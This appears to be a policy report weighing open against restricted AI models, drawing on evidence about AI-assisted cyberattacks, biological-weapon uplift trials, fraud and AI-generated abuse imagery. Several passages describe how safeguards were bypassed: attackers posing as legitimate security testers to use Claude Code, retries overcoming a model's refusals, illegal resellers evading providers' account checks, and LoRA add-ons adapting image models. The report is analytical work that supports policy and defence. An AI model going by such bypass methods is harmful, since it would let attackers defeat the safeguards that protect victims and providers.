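Whether restriction or open access is better depends on the assumption about defenders. If restriction shuts defenders out, open access is better only if it brings the success rate below about 1.73%. The result also depends on the share of attackers who switch. With a success rate of 1.5% under open access, restriction is better if fewer than 62.5% would switch. If the government can restrict the model while still giving defenders the full benefit through trusted access, restriction is better at any success rate, as long as some attackers don't switch.

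The four kinds of evidence are weakest on these points. A capability test can show that a substitute model exists, but not how many attackers would switch to it. An uplift trial could measure how much a model helps a security team, but it wouldn't show how many businesses would use the model. The answers also change over time. If an equally good open model appears after four to seven months, most of the remaining attackers can switch to it. The calculation leaves out the model's value to everyone else, which would count in favour of access.

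### Who must prove what

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand the marginal risks of AI. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) argues instead that developers should have to establish that their technology is safe when they deploy it and for as long as it operates.

The main objection to Casado's position is that waiting for observed harm is unsafe when the harm could be catastrophic. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. They add that the available evidence is biased because companies choose what to disclose and researchers study what is easy to measure.

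A small change in the chance of a rare disaster could reverse the result of the invented example, in which open access with better defences saved $0.7 million a year compared with restriction. If restriction also reduced the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack by one in 10,000, that would be worth $1 million a year on average. Nobody could detect such a small change from an incident database.

Precaution can also do harm. Restricting access might shut out defenders and raise the chance of the disaster it is meant to prevent by one in 10,000, an increase too small to detect. Restriction also does little to prevent a catastrophe if the people who would cause it can get an equivalent model elsewhere. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that measures based on limited evidence are more likely to be counterproductive, but still rejects waiting for conclusive evidence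 where the harm would be severe.

Casper and colleagues argue that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. Process rules, such as requirements to register models, assess their risks and report incidents, produce the missing evidence at a lower cost. Developers object that such rules are a burden and could lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that leading companies have already promised to do much of this, and that any stricter rules would follow from what the evidence revealed.

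This is a good answer for hosted models, because a government that learns of a problem can still have access withdrawn. It is a weaker answer for open weights, because a developer may publish a dangerous model while officials are still gathering evidence.

NTIA found in 2024 that the evidence neither justified restricting open weights nor ruled out doing so later. It also warned that evidence for a restriction might arrive only after the models had been released. As a partial solution, it proposed monitoring the leading closed models for early warning. If a government finds a dangerous capability in one of them, it can test how much that capability helps attackers and defenders before anyone releases an open model with the same capability.

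## Evidence on cyberattacks

In the autumn of 2026, British and American agencies warned that attackers were using AI more, and Japanese companies reported a surge in data breaches. One of the most detailed warnings was *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a blog post published on November 24 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that helps organisations prevent and respond to attacks. The post reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

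### The rise since September

The attackers used programs that the NCSC calls agentic offensive frameworks. Security testers originally built them to probe networks with the owners' permission. A framework connects an AI model to ordinary hacking tools, gives the model the result of each attempt and lets it choose the next step, so an attack can continue with little human attention.

The user of an attack framework has to supply the model. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers get round providers' account checks and sell access to their hosted models. The framework attracting most attention was Artex, which attackers reportedly used to break into the European Commission's systems in October.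 The FBI had already warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and that the frameworks' tools gave them nothing a typical attacker would lack. The advantages were speed, low cost and thoroughness. A company might leave an old access key unnoticed on a neglected page of its website for years, but software that checks everything can find it in minutes. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some attacks caused downtime and others gave the intruders a foothold for later. The NCSC thinks good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The attacks are also easy to detect for now because the frameworks create so much conspicuous activity on a network.

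Martin's account gives no figure for the rise, which could be 50% or tenfold. The rise also appeared suddenly. On September 22, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Officials were still saying something similar on November 3, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). These statements may be compatible with the November 24 post, because the officials were comparing exploitation with the number of newly discovered flaws, whereas the attacks in the post used old weaknesses. The NCSC may also have needed a couple of months to recognise the pattern.

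The NCSC's annual figures end too early to help. In the year to August 31, 2026, the agency received 1,831 reports of attacks (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). Of these, 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant. The NCSC's review of the previous year listed 1,727 reports, with 429 needing support and 204 nationally significant. Unless the agency changed how it classifies incidents, nationally significant ones fell by more than half in a year when AI models became much better at hacking.

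### What the NCSC expects by 2028

The attacks since September fit what the NCSC predicted in 2025. In its assessment of the period to 2027, the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly make parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient, leading to more frequent and intense attacks. It expected this to happen through better versions of existing methods rather than new kinds of threat, according to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*.

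The NCSC's newer assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, covers the period to 2028. In its annual review, the agency considers it "highly likely" that by then attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. British intelligence analysts use "highly likely" to mean a probability of roughly 80% to 90%. The agency also considers it highly likely that attackers will use AI to exploit known flaws in ageing infrastructure technology, and that China and Russia will routinely use AI in cyber operations.

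EconoTimes' *UK Cyber Agency Warns AI Malware Could Target Critical Infrastructure* (2026) notes that the two infrastructure forecasts describe potential attacks, not ones that have occurred. The NCSC bases its assessments partly on classified intelligence, so outsiders can't fully check them.

### Japan's breach notifications

Businesses in Japan report leaks of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission. They reported 2,094 cases of unauthorised access between April 1 and October 16, 2026, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). Subtracting the September and October figures leaves 961 for April to August.

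| Period | Reports | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025 (April 2025 to March 2026) | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to August 2026 | 961 | 6.3 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10.1 |
| October 1 to 16, 2026 | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate of reports in October was about five times September's and 15 times the previous year's. Reports had been increasing since the spring, but much more slowly.

The commission counts notifications rather than attacks, and a single break-in can produce many notifications if the victim handles data for other companies. For example, if an email platform with 200 business customers is breached, all 200 might have to report it. This may explain part of the increase, since a private survey found that breaches through outsourced services such as email platforms were surging (Tuoi Tre News, *Data breaches via outsourced services surge in Japan*, 2026). But the figures leave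 out financial and telecommunications firms, so they miss some breaches. The widely quoted total of 260 million people, about twice Japan's population, counts many people more than once.

The published totals don't identify which attackers used AI. *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, 2026) describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools, and *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses* (News On Japan) mentions concern that the hackers used Chinese-developed AI. The News On Japan article also cites experts who say slow decisions inside Japanese organisations let the damage spread. The timing matches the rise in Britain, where the NCSC linked the attacks to AI. That makes AI a plausible cause of part of the surge, but the notifications alone can't show how large a part.

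### The FBI warning and VulnCheck's counts

On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). The FBI does attribute the activity to AI, but such warnings are meant to get defenders to act. Unlike a regular count, the warning doesn't establish how many campaigns there were in earlier months. Some of the targeted organisations may also have kept the attackers out.

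*Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports that researchers and software makers had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck, a security firm that tracks these flaws, attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

Even with a steady share, the number of exploited flaws may have doubled along with the number of known ones. If the share applies to both years' totals, attackers exploited about 1,400 of the flaws recorded in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 of those recorded in 2025.

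Neither number measures how many attacks took place. Attackers can use one flaw against thousands of organisations, and an attack through a stolen password may not involve a recorded flaw. The attacks the NCSC described relied on old weaknesses, so they would add little to VulnCheck's count of new ones. VulnCheck's attribution to AI also concerns the discovery of flaws, and companies make many of these discoveries while searching their own products for flaws to fix.

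### Attacks documented by providers

Providers of hosted models can say much more about individual attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about a group that it believed with high confidence was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Its members told Claude that they were doing legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making a handful of important decisions in each attack.

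The account drew much criticism. In *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Goodin of Ars Technica reported that outside security researchers doubted attackers could get so much more out of a model than its ordinary users do. They also pointed to the low success rate and the group's reliance on freely available tools. Other critics complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces that would help defenders look for the same intruders. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes supplied login details that didn't work. It also corrected an early statement that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, changing it to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

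Anthropic could read the group's requests, so there is little reason to doubt that the campaign happened. The 80% to 90% figure is Claude's share of the work, and it does not measure what the group could have achieved without Claude. A state-backed group could probably have attacked the same 30 organisations with more staff or another model. The case shows that a hosted model's safeguards can fail against a patient attacker, but that the provider can still notice the attack and close the accounts.

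Criminals with fewer resources have also used Claude. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them.

Documented cases that name an open-weight model are rarer. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), from Google's Threat Intelligence Group, describes one. Hackers working for Russian military intelligence attacked Ukraine with malware that used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, to generate commands as the malware ran. The malware reached the model through Hugging Face's hosted service, so Hugging Face could have cut off access, but the hackers could then have switched to their own copy of the model.

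### What the models can do in tests

To find out what attackers might do with the strongest models, AISI tests the models on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. It used these networks to compare open and closed models.

An earlier range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. No model finished it until Anthropic's Mythos Preview did in April 2026. AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It has stronger defences, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. On December 1 AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved it. The times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

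| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At the median price, attacking a hundred such networks would cost about $17,000, which many criminal groups could afford. The models also built and repaired their own tools and tested their own ideas about where the network was weak, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

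The same day, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* told organisations to reassess their risks. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* sets out the test's limits. Zero Energy was smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems, no real users and no security team to notice the intruder and respond. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a configuration mistake gave them more initial access than intended. The NCSC warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But it thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that don't meet its basic standards.

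Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by a security company, reports more mixed results. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate at finding and exploiting flaws was 100%, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its success rate at evading detection was 52%, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

That last result seems to conflict with OpenAI's rating of the model. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if, without human help, it can either develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. OpenAI thinks both Astra models reach this level, and AISI considers the Zero Energy results consistent with that. The disagreement probably arises because the testers define "hardened" differently. Zero Energy had strong technical controls but nobody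 monitoring it, and the evasion score suggests that a watchful security team would still make a considerable difference.

In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Nobody was misusing the models, but the incidents confirm that their skills carry over from simulations to weakly defended real systems.

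Open models were further behind. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until about step 11 of 32 and then stalled. Open models were cheaper, however. According to AISI, a long run on the range cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with Opus 4.6. Safeguards barely hindered the testers, who overcame occasional refusals by DeepSeek's model by retrying a few times.

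The NCSC expects open models to reach cyber ability comparable to that of the Astra models during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months.

### Whether AI makes attacks more frequent

There is fairly good evidence that AI-assisted attacks have increased since September, but poor evidence of how much. The NCSC hears from victims in many sectors, and the frameworks used in these attacks generate conspicuous activity that should help investigators recognise them. The FBI has also seen AI-enabled campaigns over much of the same period.

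An increase in AI-assisted attacks doesn't have to mean more attacks overall. If a gang that ran 100 attacks a month by hand switches 60 of them to an AI framework, the number of AI-assisted attacks goes from zero to 60 and the total stays at 100. Such switching probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because a gang that needs less labour for each attack can make more of them. Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, says attackers can automate so readily partly because an exploit either works or doesn't, which gives the software a clear signal of success. Japan's figures also suggest a large rise in total breaches. But measuring AI's effect would require a series that counts all attacks and separates those that used AI, and none has been published.

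### Whether AI gives attackers new abilities

Evidence from real attacks up to December 2026 mostly suggests that attackers have not used new methods. The NCSC found that attacks relied on old weaknesses and common tools, and critics of Anthropic's espionage report said much the same of the campaign it described.

However, frameworks that use old methods can still help people who couldn't use those methods before. The NCSC credits the frameworks with "an uplift in capability", even though their tools are ordinary. Someone who could run a single hacking tool but couldn't plan a whole intrusion may now be able to complete one. This claim is plausible but rests on the agency's judgement. A trial measuring how much the frameworks help novices would be better evidence.

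The evidence that AI provides new abilities is much stronger in tests than in real attacks. A model that gets through Zero Energy on its own for $168 is doing work that used to require skilled specialists, and GPT-5.6 Sol, released the same year, could not do it at all. Nobody has yet documented criminals using a model with that level of skill in an attack. Whether they can depends on how well OpenAI's safeguards work and on when an open model reaches the same level.

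### Whether open weights caused the rise

This claim has the weakest support. The NCSC names two sources, cheap open models and illegally resold access to hosted models, and Martin's account doesn't give the share of attacks that used each. The timing fits the claim, since GLM-5.2 came out in June and Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in late July, shortly before the rise began. But hosted models also improved over the summer, and the attackers needed the frameworks as well as a model.

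Even a full breakdown by source would not show which source a government should act on, because attackers who lost access to one could switch to the other. Acting on both would be more effective.

States are the attackers least likely to depend on commercial or open-source AI tools. In the year to May 2026, the NCSC believed that state actors were linked to about 75% of the incidents it handled involving critical infrastructure and its supporting organisations. The most capable states can adapt models or build their own systems, and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance expects the most advanced AI operations to remain limited to them, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The alliance expects most other groups to rely on commercial or open-source tools, so limits on open weights would mainly affect criminals and activists.

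The rise in late 2026 is also a poor guide to the effect of later releases, because the best open models were then months behind the closed ones at hacking. If a developer publishes the weights of a model in 2027 that can solve Zero Energy, a reseller's account would no longer be a close substitute unless it gave attackers an equally capable model with its safeguards disabled. Open weights could then add much more to the risk than they appear to have so far.

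## Evidence on biological weapons, fraud and sexual images

The evidence on biological weapons, fraud and sexual images differs from the evidence on cyberattacks, and it also differs among the three. Analysts who search for child abuse images can examine the images themselves. Fraud victims can report how much money they lost, but may not know whether the voice on the phone was synthetic. Researchers studying biological weapons have had to rely on experiments.

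### Early trials on planning a biological attack

The main fear is that a model could give an untrained person help that used to require an experienced biologist. Two trials published in January 2024 tested part of this by asking people to write plans for a biological attack.

RAND, an American research organisation, asked small teams to plan a biological attack, giving some only the internet and others the internet plus one of two AI models. Experts scored the plans and found no significant difference in how workable they were. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports a p-value of 0.64, meaning that if the models had made no difference, chance alone would have produced a gap at least this large 64% of the time. The study had only 15 teams, and some participants had trouble getting past the models' refusals.

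OpenAI's trial was larger, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Some in each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a ten-point accuracy scale, biologists with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Both results are compatible with a small benefit or with none. The trials used models that are now far out of date, and neither tested whether anyone could carry out a plan.

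### The Active Site laboratory trial

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran a laboratory study of whether large language models help novices do biology work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the study in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, each participant worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one used to carry genes into cells.

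The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions for reaching them. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the chance of success to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

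Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. Outside forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The other results lean towards a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also had more people reach 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the main measure.

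The trial also left out obstacles that a real attacker would face. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the work, and let people do the tasks separately instead of as one project. But an attacker could spend longer than eight weeks and study at home, which the participants were not allowed to do.

### Why high test scores don't carry over to the laboratory

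Models did very well on written tests before the Active Site trial began. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. Participants in the trial could use o3.

Novices also do much better with AI when the whole task is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study with 57 novices. Ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. The other 47, who had a scientific or technical background, did longer tasks that involved programming. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

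Part of the explanation is that experts write the test questions, using the right technical terms and including the relevant facts. A novice whose cells are dying has to notice the problem, describe it to the model and judge whether the answer makes sense. People in the Active Site trial who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, which suggests that limited access to the models was not their main obstacle.

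Laboratory work also depends on manual skill and recognising what a healthy sample looks like, which are hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

The models also made mistakes, often suggesting the wrong sequences and materials in the DNA assembly task. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

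Better planning could still matter even if laboratory work stays difficult. In an invented example, 20% of novices can produce a workable plan and 5% of those can carry it out, so 1% succeed. If a model raises the first figure to 80% and the second stays at 5%, 4% succeed. But the Active Site participants had to find their own methods as well as carry them out, and their completion rate did not visibly rise, so planning was probably not their main barrier.

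### What older trials can show about newer models

The models in the Active Site trial were well over a year old by December 2026. Newer models could reduce some of the problems participants had, for example by making fewer errors with DNA sequences or responding to a confused user with the right questions. Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology models have reduced such errors since their trial, and they warn against treating their result as a worst case.

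Software built around a model can also make it more capable. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that AI agents outperformed the median human expert on tasks including DNA design and laboratory automation. It adds that such software can sometimes get help that the model would refuse to give directly. Manual skill will probably improve more slowly, unless machines do more of the work.

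Most of the results on later models come from their developers and concern planning. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* records a trial in which people using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it, and people using the smaller Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Anthropic later reported that PhD-level biologists scored 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5 as without it. In its trial of Mythos Preview, experts averaged 0.64 out of 1 with AI help and 0.37 without it, a ratio of about 1.7. Graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

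These ratios don't show that newer models help less. The people and tasks differed, and experts start from a higher score, which leaves less room for improvement. Someone who scores 0.37 without help can't improve more than 2.7-fold on a scale that ends at 1.

In November 2026, the company Reflection gave novices either an early version of its new model, Beam, or Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open model that was already available. The novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus and did not know which model they were using. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the trial was meant to estimate the marginal risk of releasing Beam. It was too small for statistical significance and involved no laboratory work, so it can't settle how large that risk is. Reflection is at an early stage of running laboratory trials for more capable models.

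The Active Site trial is therefore best read as a measure of how much mid-2025 models helped novices. If open models have stayed about four to seven months behind, anyone can now download a model at least as capable as those in the trial, so its result gives a rough idea of the help that governments can no longer withdraw. The trial doesn't show the most a novice could do with GPT-6.2 Astra, or how much any of these models would help a trained biologist in the lab.

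The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several developers added safeguards to models released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons. Those results are a reason for precaution, but they do not show that the models provide such help.

### Fraud losses and AI's share of them

Fraud certainly causes harm, but it is hard to tell how much of that harm to attribute to AI. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports from victims, counted AI-linked complaints separately for the first time in its report on 2025. The figures below come from PPC Land and iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, and the shares and averages are calculated from them.

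| | Linked to AI | All complaints | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 22,364 | 1,008,597 | 2.2% |
| Reported losses | $893 million | $20.9 billion | 4.3% |
| Losses to investment scams | $632 million | $8.6 billion | 7.3% |
| Average loss per complaint | $39,900 | $20,700 | – |

The average AI-linked complaint involved nearly twice as much money as the average complaint overall. Much of the difference could come from the type of scam rather than from AI itself, because investment scams, which tend to involve large sums, make up 71% of AI-linked losses but only 41% of all losses.

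The FBI counts a complaint as linked to AI if the complaint mentions AI. A victim who never realises that a photograph or voice was fake won't mention AI, and the bureau acknowledges that its figures may be too low. The count can also overstate AI's effect, since some of these frauds would have succeeded without it.

Total reported losses rose by 26% in 2025, or about $4.3 billion. If every reported AI-linked loss was new that year and would not have occurred without AI, AI would explain about a fifth of the increase. For AI to explain all of it, the true AI-linked losses would have to be nearly five times the reported figure. That is possible, since victims may often not notice that AI was used, but the complaints don't demonstrate it. The number of complaints also rose, from 859,532 to 1,008,597 according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*,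 so there was more reported crime of many kinds.

Experiments can isolate AI's contribution better, but they answer a narrower question. In 2024 Fred Heiding and colleagues sent phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a link, to 101 volunteers. Generic emails persuaded 12% of recipients to click. Emails that human experts tailored to each person persuaded 54%, as did tailored emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself. AI can produce such emails much more cheaply than experts can, so more victims will probably receive convincing ones. The experiment measured only clicks, so it doesn't show how much money people would have lost.

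Neither the FBI's totals nor the experiment shows which models criminals use. A request for a polite email about an overdue invoice looks harmless, so a fraudster may have little need for an open model. Because 2025 is the first year with separate figures for AI-linked fraud, they can't yet show how fast it is growing.

### Child abuse images and downloadable models

Analysts can count harmful sexual images directly. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse material and works to remove it, assesses whether each image or video meets the legal definition. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the foundation identified 6,310 AI-generated still images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025.

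Over a longer period, the trend is less steady than that increase suggests. The Internet Watch Foundation found 8,029 AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up 14% from 2024, according to its report *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026). The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443. Subtracting the videos from both totals implies that still images fell from about 7,000 to about 4,500. They then rose sharply in 2026. Offenders may have moved to video as the tools improved, or analysts may have come across different forums, since each year's count depends partly on where they look.

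AI videos still made up only about 5% of the 63,682 criminal videos listed for 2025 in the Internet Watch Foundation's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025*. But the foundation put 65% of the AI videos in the most serious legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes open-source models as offenders' "tool of choice". Offenders run these models on their own computers, where providers can't monitor them. They also adapt them with small add-on files called LoRAs, which change what a model produces without altering its original weights. LoRAs take far less computing to make than ordinary fine-tuning and are easy to copy and share. On one dark-web forum in December 2025, analysts found 202 of these custom models, including some that reproduced the likenesses of known victims.

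These images can show real people in invented scenes. Some offenders use AI to make new images of children whose abuse others recorded years ago, so a survivor may see new images of herself as a child. The foundation rejects the suggestion that synthetic images are a harmless substitute and says there is no evidence that they reduce offending.

The counts are a minimum because they miss much of this activity, which offenders hide by keeping models on private devices or sharing them over encrypted networks. They still provide much firmer evidence about open models than there is for fraud or biology, because analysts have seen both the adapted models and the discussions of how offenders use them. This supports the 2024 conclusion of Kapoor and colleagues that open models add considerable risk in the case of sexual images.

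Report Remove is a British service that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken down. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports about images that the child believed to be fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those images may have been made with ordinary editing software. Overall use of the service also grew, so part of the rise may come from more children knowing about it.

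### The Grok episode

The largest known episode of this kind came from a hosted service, the chatbot Grok. Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, and people can use it on the social network X. In late December 2025, large numbers of users discovered they could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to show the person in a bikini or less. Grok posted the altered image publicly, where the person and their acquaintances could see it. Most of the targets were women.

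The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had posted and estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or roughly 190 a minute. About 23,000 of these appeared to show children. "Sexualised" is a broader category than illegal or non-consensual, and includes adults in swimwear. The 23,000 can't be compared directly with the Internet Watch Foundation's figure of 8,029 for 2025, because the foundation counts only material that meets the legal definition of child sexual abuse.

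On January 9, 2026, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. The following week it announced that it had blocked edits showing real people in revealing clothing. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X. In early February, Reuters journalists found that Grok would still sometimes make sexualised images of a person, even after they told it that the person had not consented.

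Many of the people who used Grok this way could have found another tool. "Nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, had existed for years. In Spain in 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims of these apps, and investigators identified 11 boys who had made or circulated the images. But Grok's users did not have to search for a disreputable website or have any technical skill, and Grok gave them an audience. They would probably have made far fewer images if they had first needed to install a model.

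Committed offenders seem warier of hosted tools. The Internet Watch Foundation has seen dark-web communities warn members against using them, including Grok's image generator, because a provider could keep records that identify users. Some forums ban people who try to use such tools. But in January 2026 the foundation reported sexualised images of girls aged 11 to 13 on a dark-web forum, where users claimed to have made them with Grok.

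### Where open and hosted models matter most

| Harm | How well documented it is | Evidence of AI's contribution | Main route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Inferred from tests and trials | Clear on computer tasks, modest and uncertain in the laboratory | Unknown |
| Fraud | Large, measured losses | At least $893 million linked to AI in one year, with an unknown share caused by it | Unknown |
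| Child abuse images | Analysts find thousands of examples a year | Direct, since AI made the images | Mostly downloaded models |
| Sexualised images of classmates, acquaintances and strangers | Widespread, with poor counts | Direct, where investigators can identify the tool | Hosted services and apps |

Bengio and colleagues similarly judge that the use of AI for scams and intimate images is well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are.

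The boundary between open and hosted models is less clear in practice than in the table. The operator of a nudify app can download an open image model, remove its restrictions and sell the results through a website. Customers use a hosted service, but the original model's developer has no control over it. A government can still act against the operator, the payment company or the app store.

Limits on frontier models would do little about sexual images, because image models capable of making them are already in circulation and many run on home computers. The Grok episode didn't depend on a new capability either. It happened because a provider offered image editing to a huge audience with weak safeguards, and that provider could narrow or withdraw the feature.

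The case for restricting a new model is stronger for biological weapons, even though there is less evidence of harm, because one successful attack could kill a very large number of people. Whether to publish the weights also matters more here than for fraud, because publication gives up the safeguards of a hosted service, and fraudsters already have adequate tools. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data might still offer some protection after publication. How much these measures help depends on whether future models can guide novices through the laboratory work that most of the Active Site participants failed to complete, and finding out will take new laboratory trials.

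## Limits on who may use a hosted model

Restricting a model works best when attackers lose access to it and defenders keep it. Providers of hosted models try to achieve this through trusted access. They verify each applicant's identity and assess the risk of admitting them. Based on that risk, they assign the account a tier, which determines the capabilities it can use. They then monitor the account and can lower its tier or close it.

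### Structured access

The idea goes back to Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022). Researchers who worried about misuse then mostly debated which parts of their work to publish. Shevlane, at the University of Oxford, argued that withholding parts couldn't separate good uses from bad ones, because anyone who knows enough to run a model can run it for either. For example, Microsoft researchers released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the code that produced its text, because its replies were often offensive. Users couldn't generate replies until they found replacement code online, and then they could use the chatbot for anything.

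Structured access means letting people use a model within set limits without giving them the model file. The developer has to prevent harmful use and stop users from altering or copying the model to escape the limits. Shevlane therefore thought structured access worked best on hosted models.

The limits can be in the software or in the procedure for getting access. A developer who doesn't want a model to diagnose illnesses could leave medical text out of the training data, but that would also make the model useless to a medical student. The developer could instead train on the text and turn away users who want diagnoses. OpenAI used procedural limits with GPT-3, treating some uses as generally safe, banning others such as spam, and judging the rest case by case.

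### Project Glasswing

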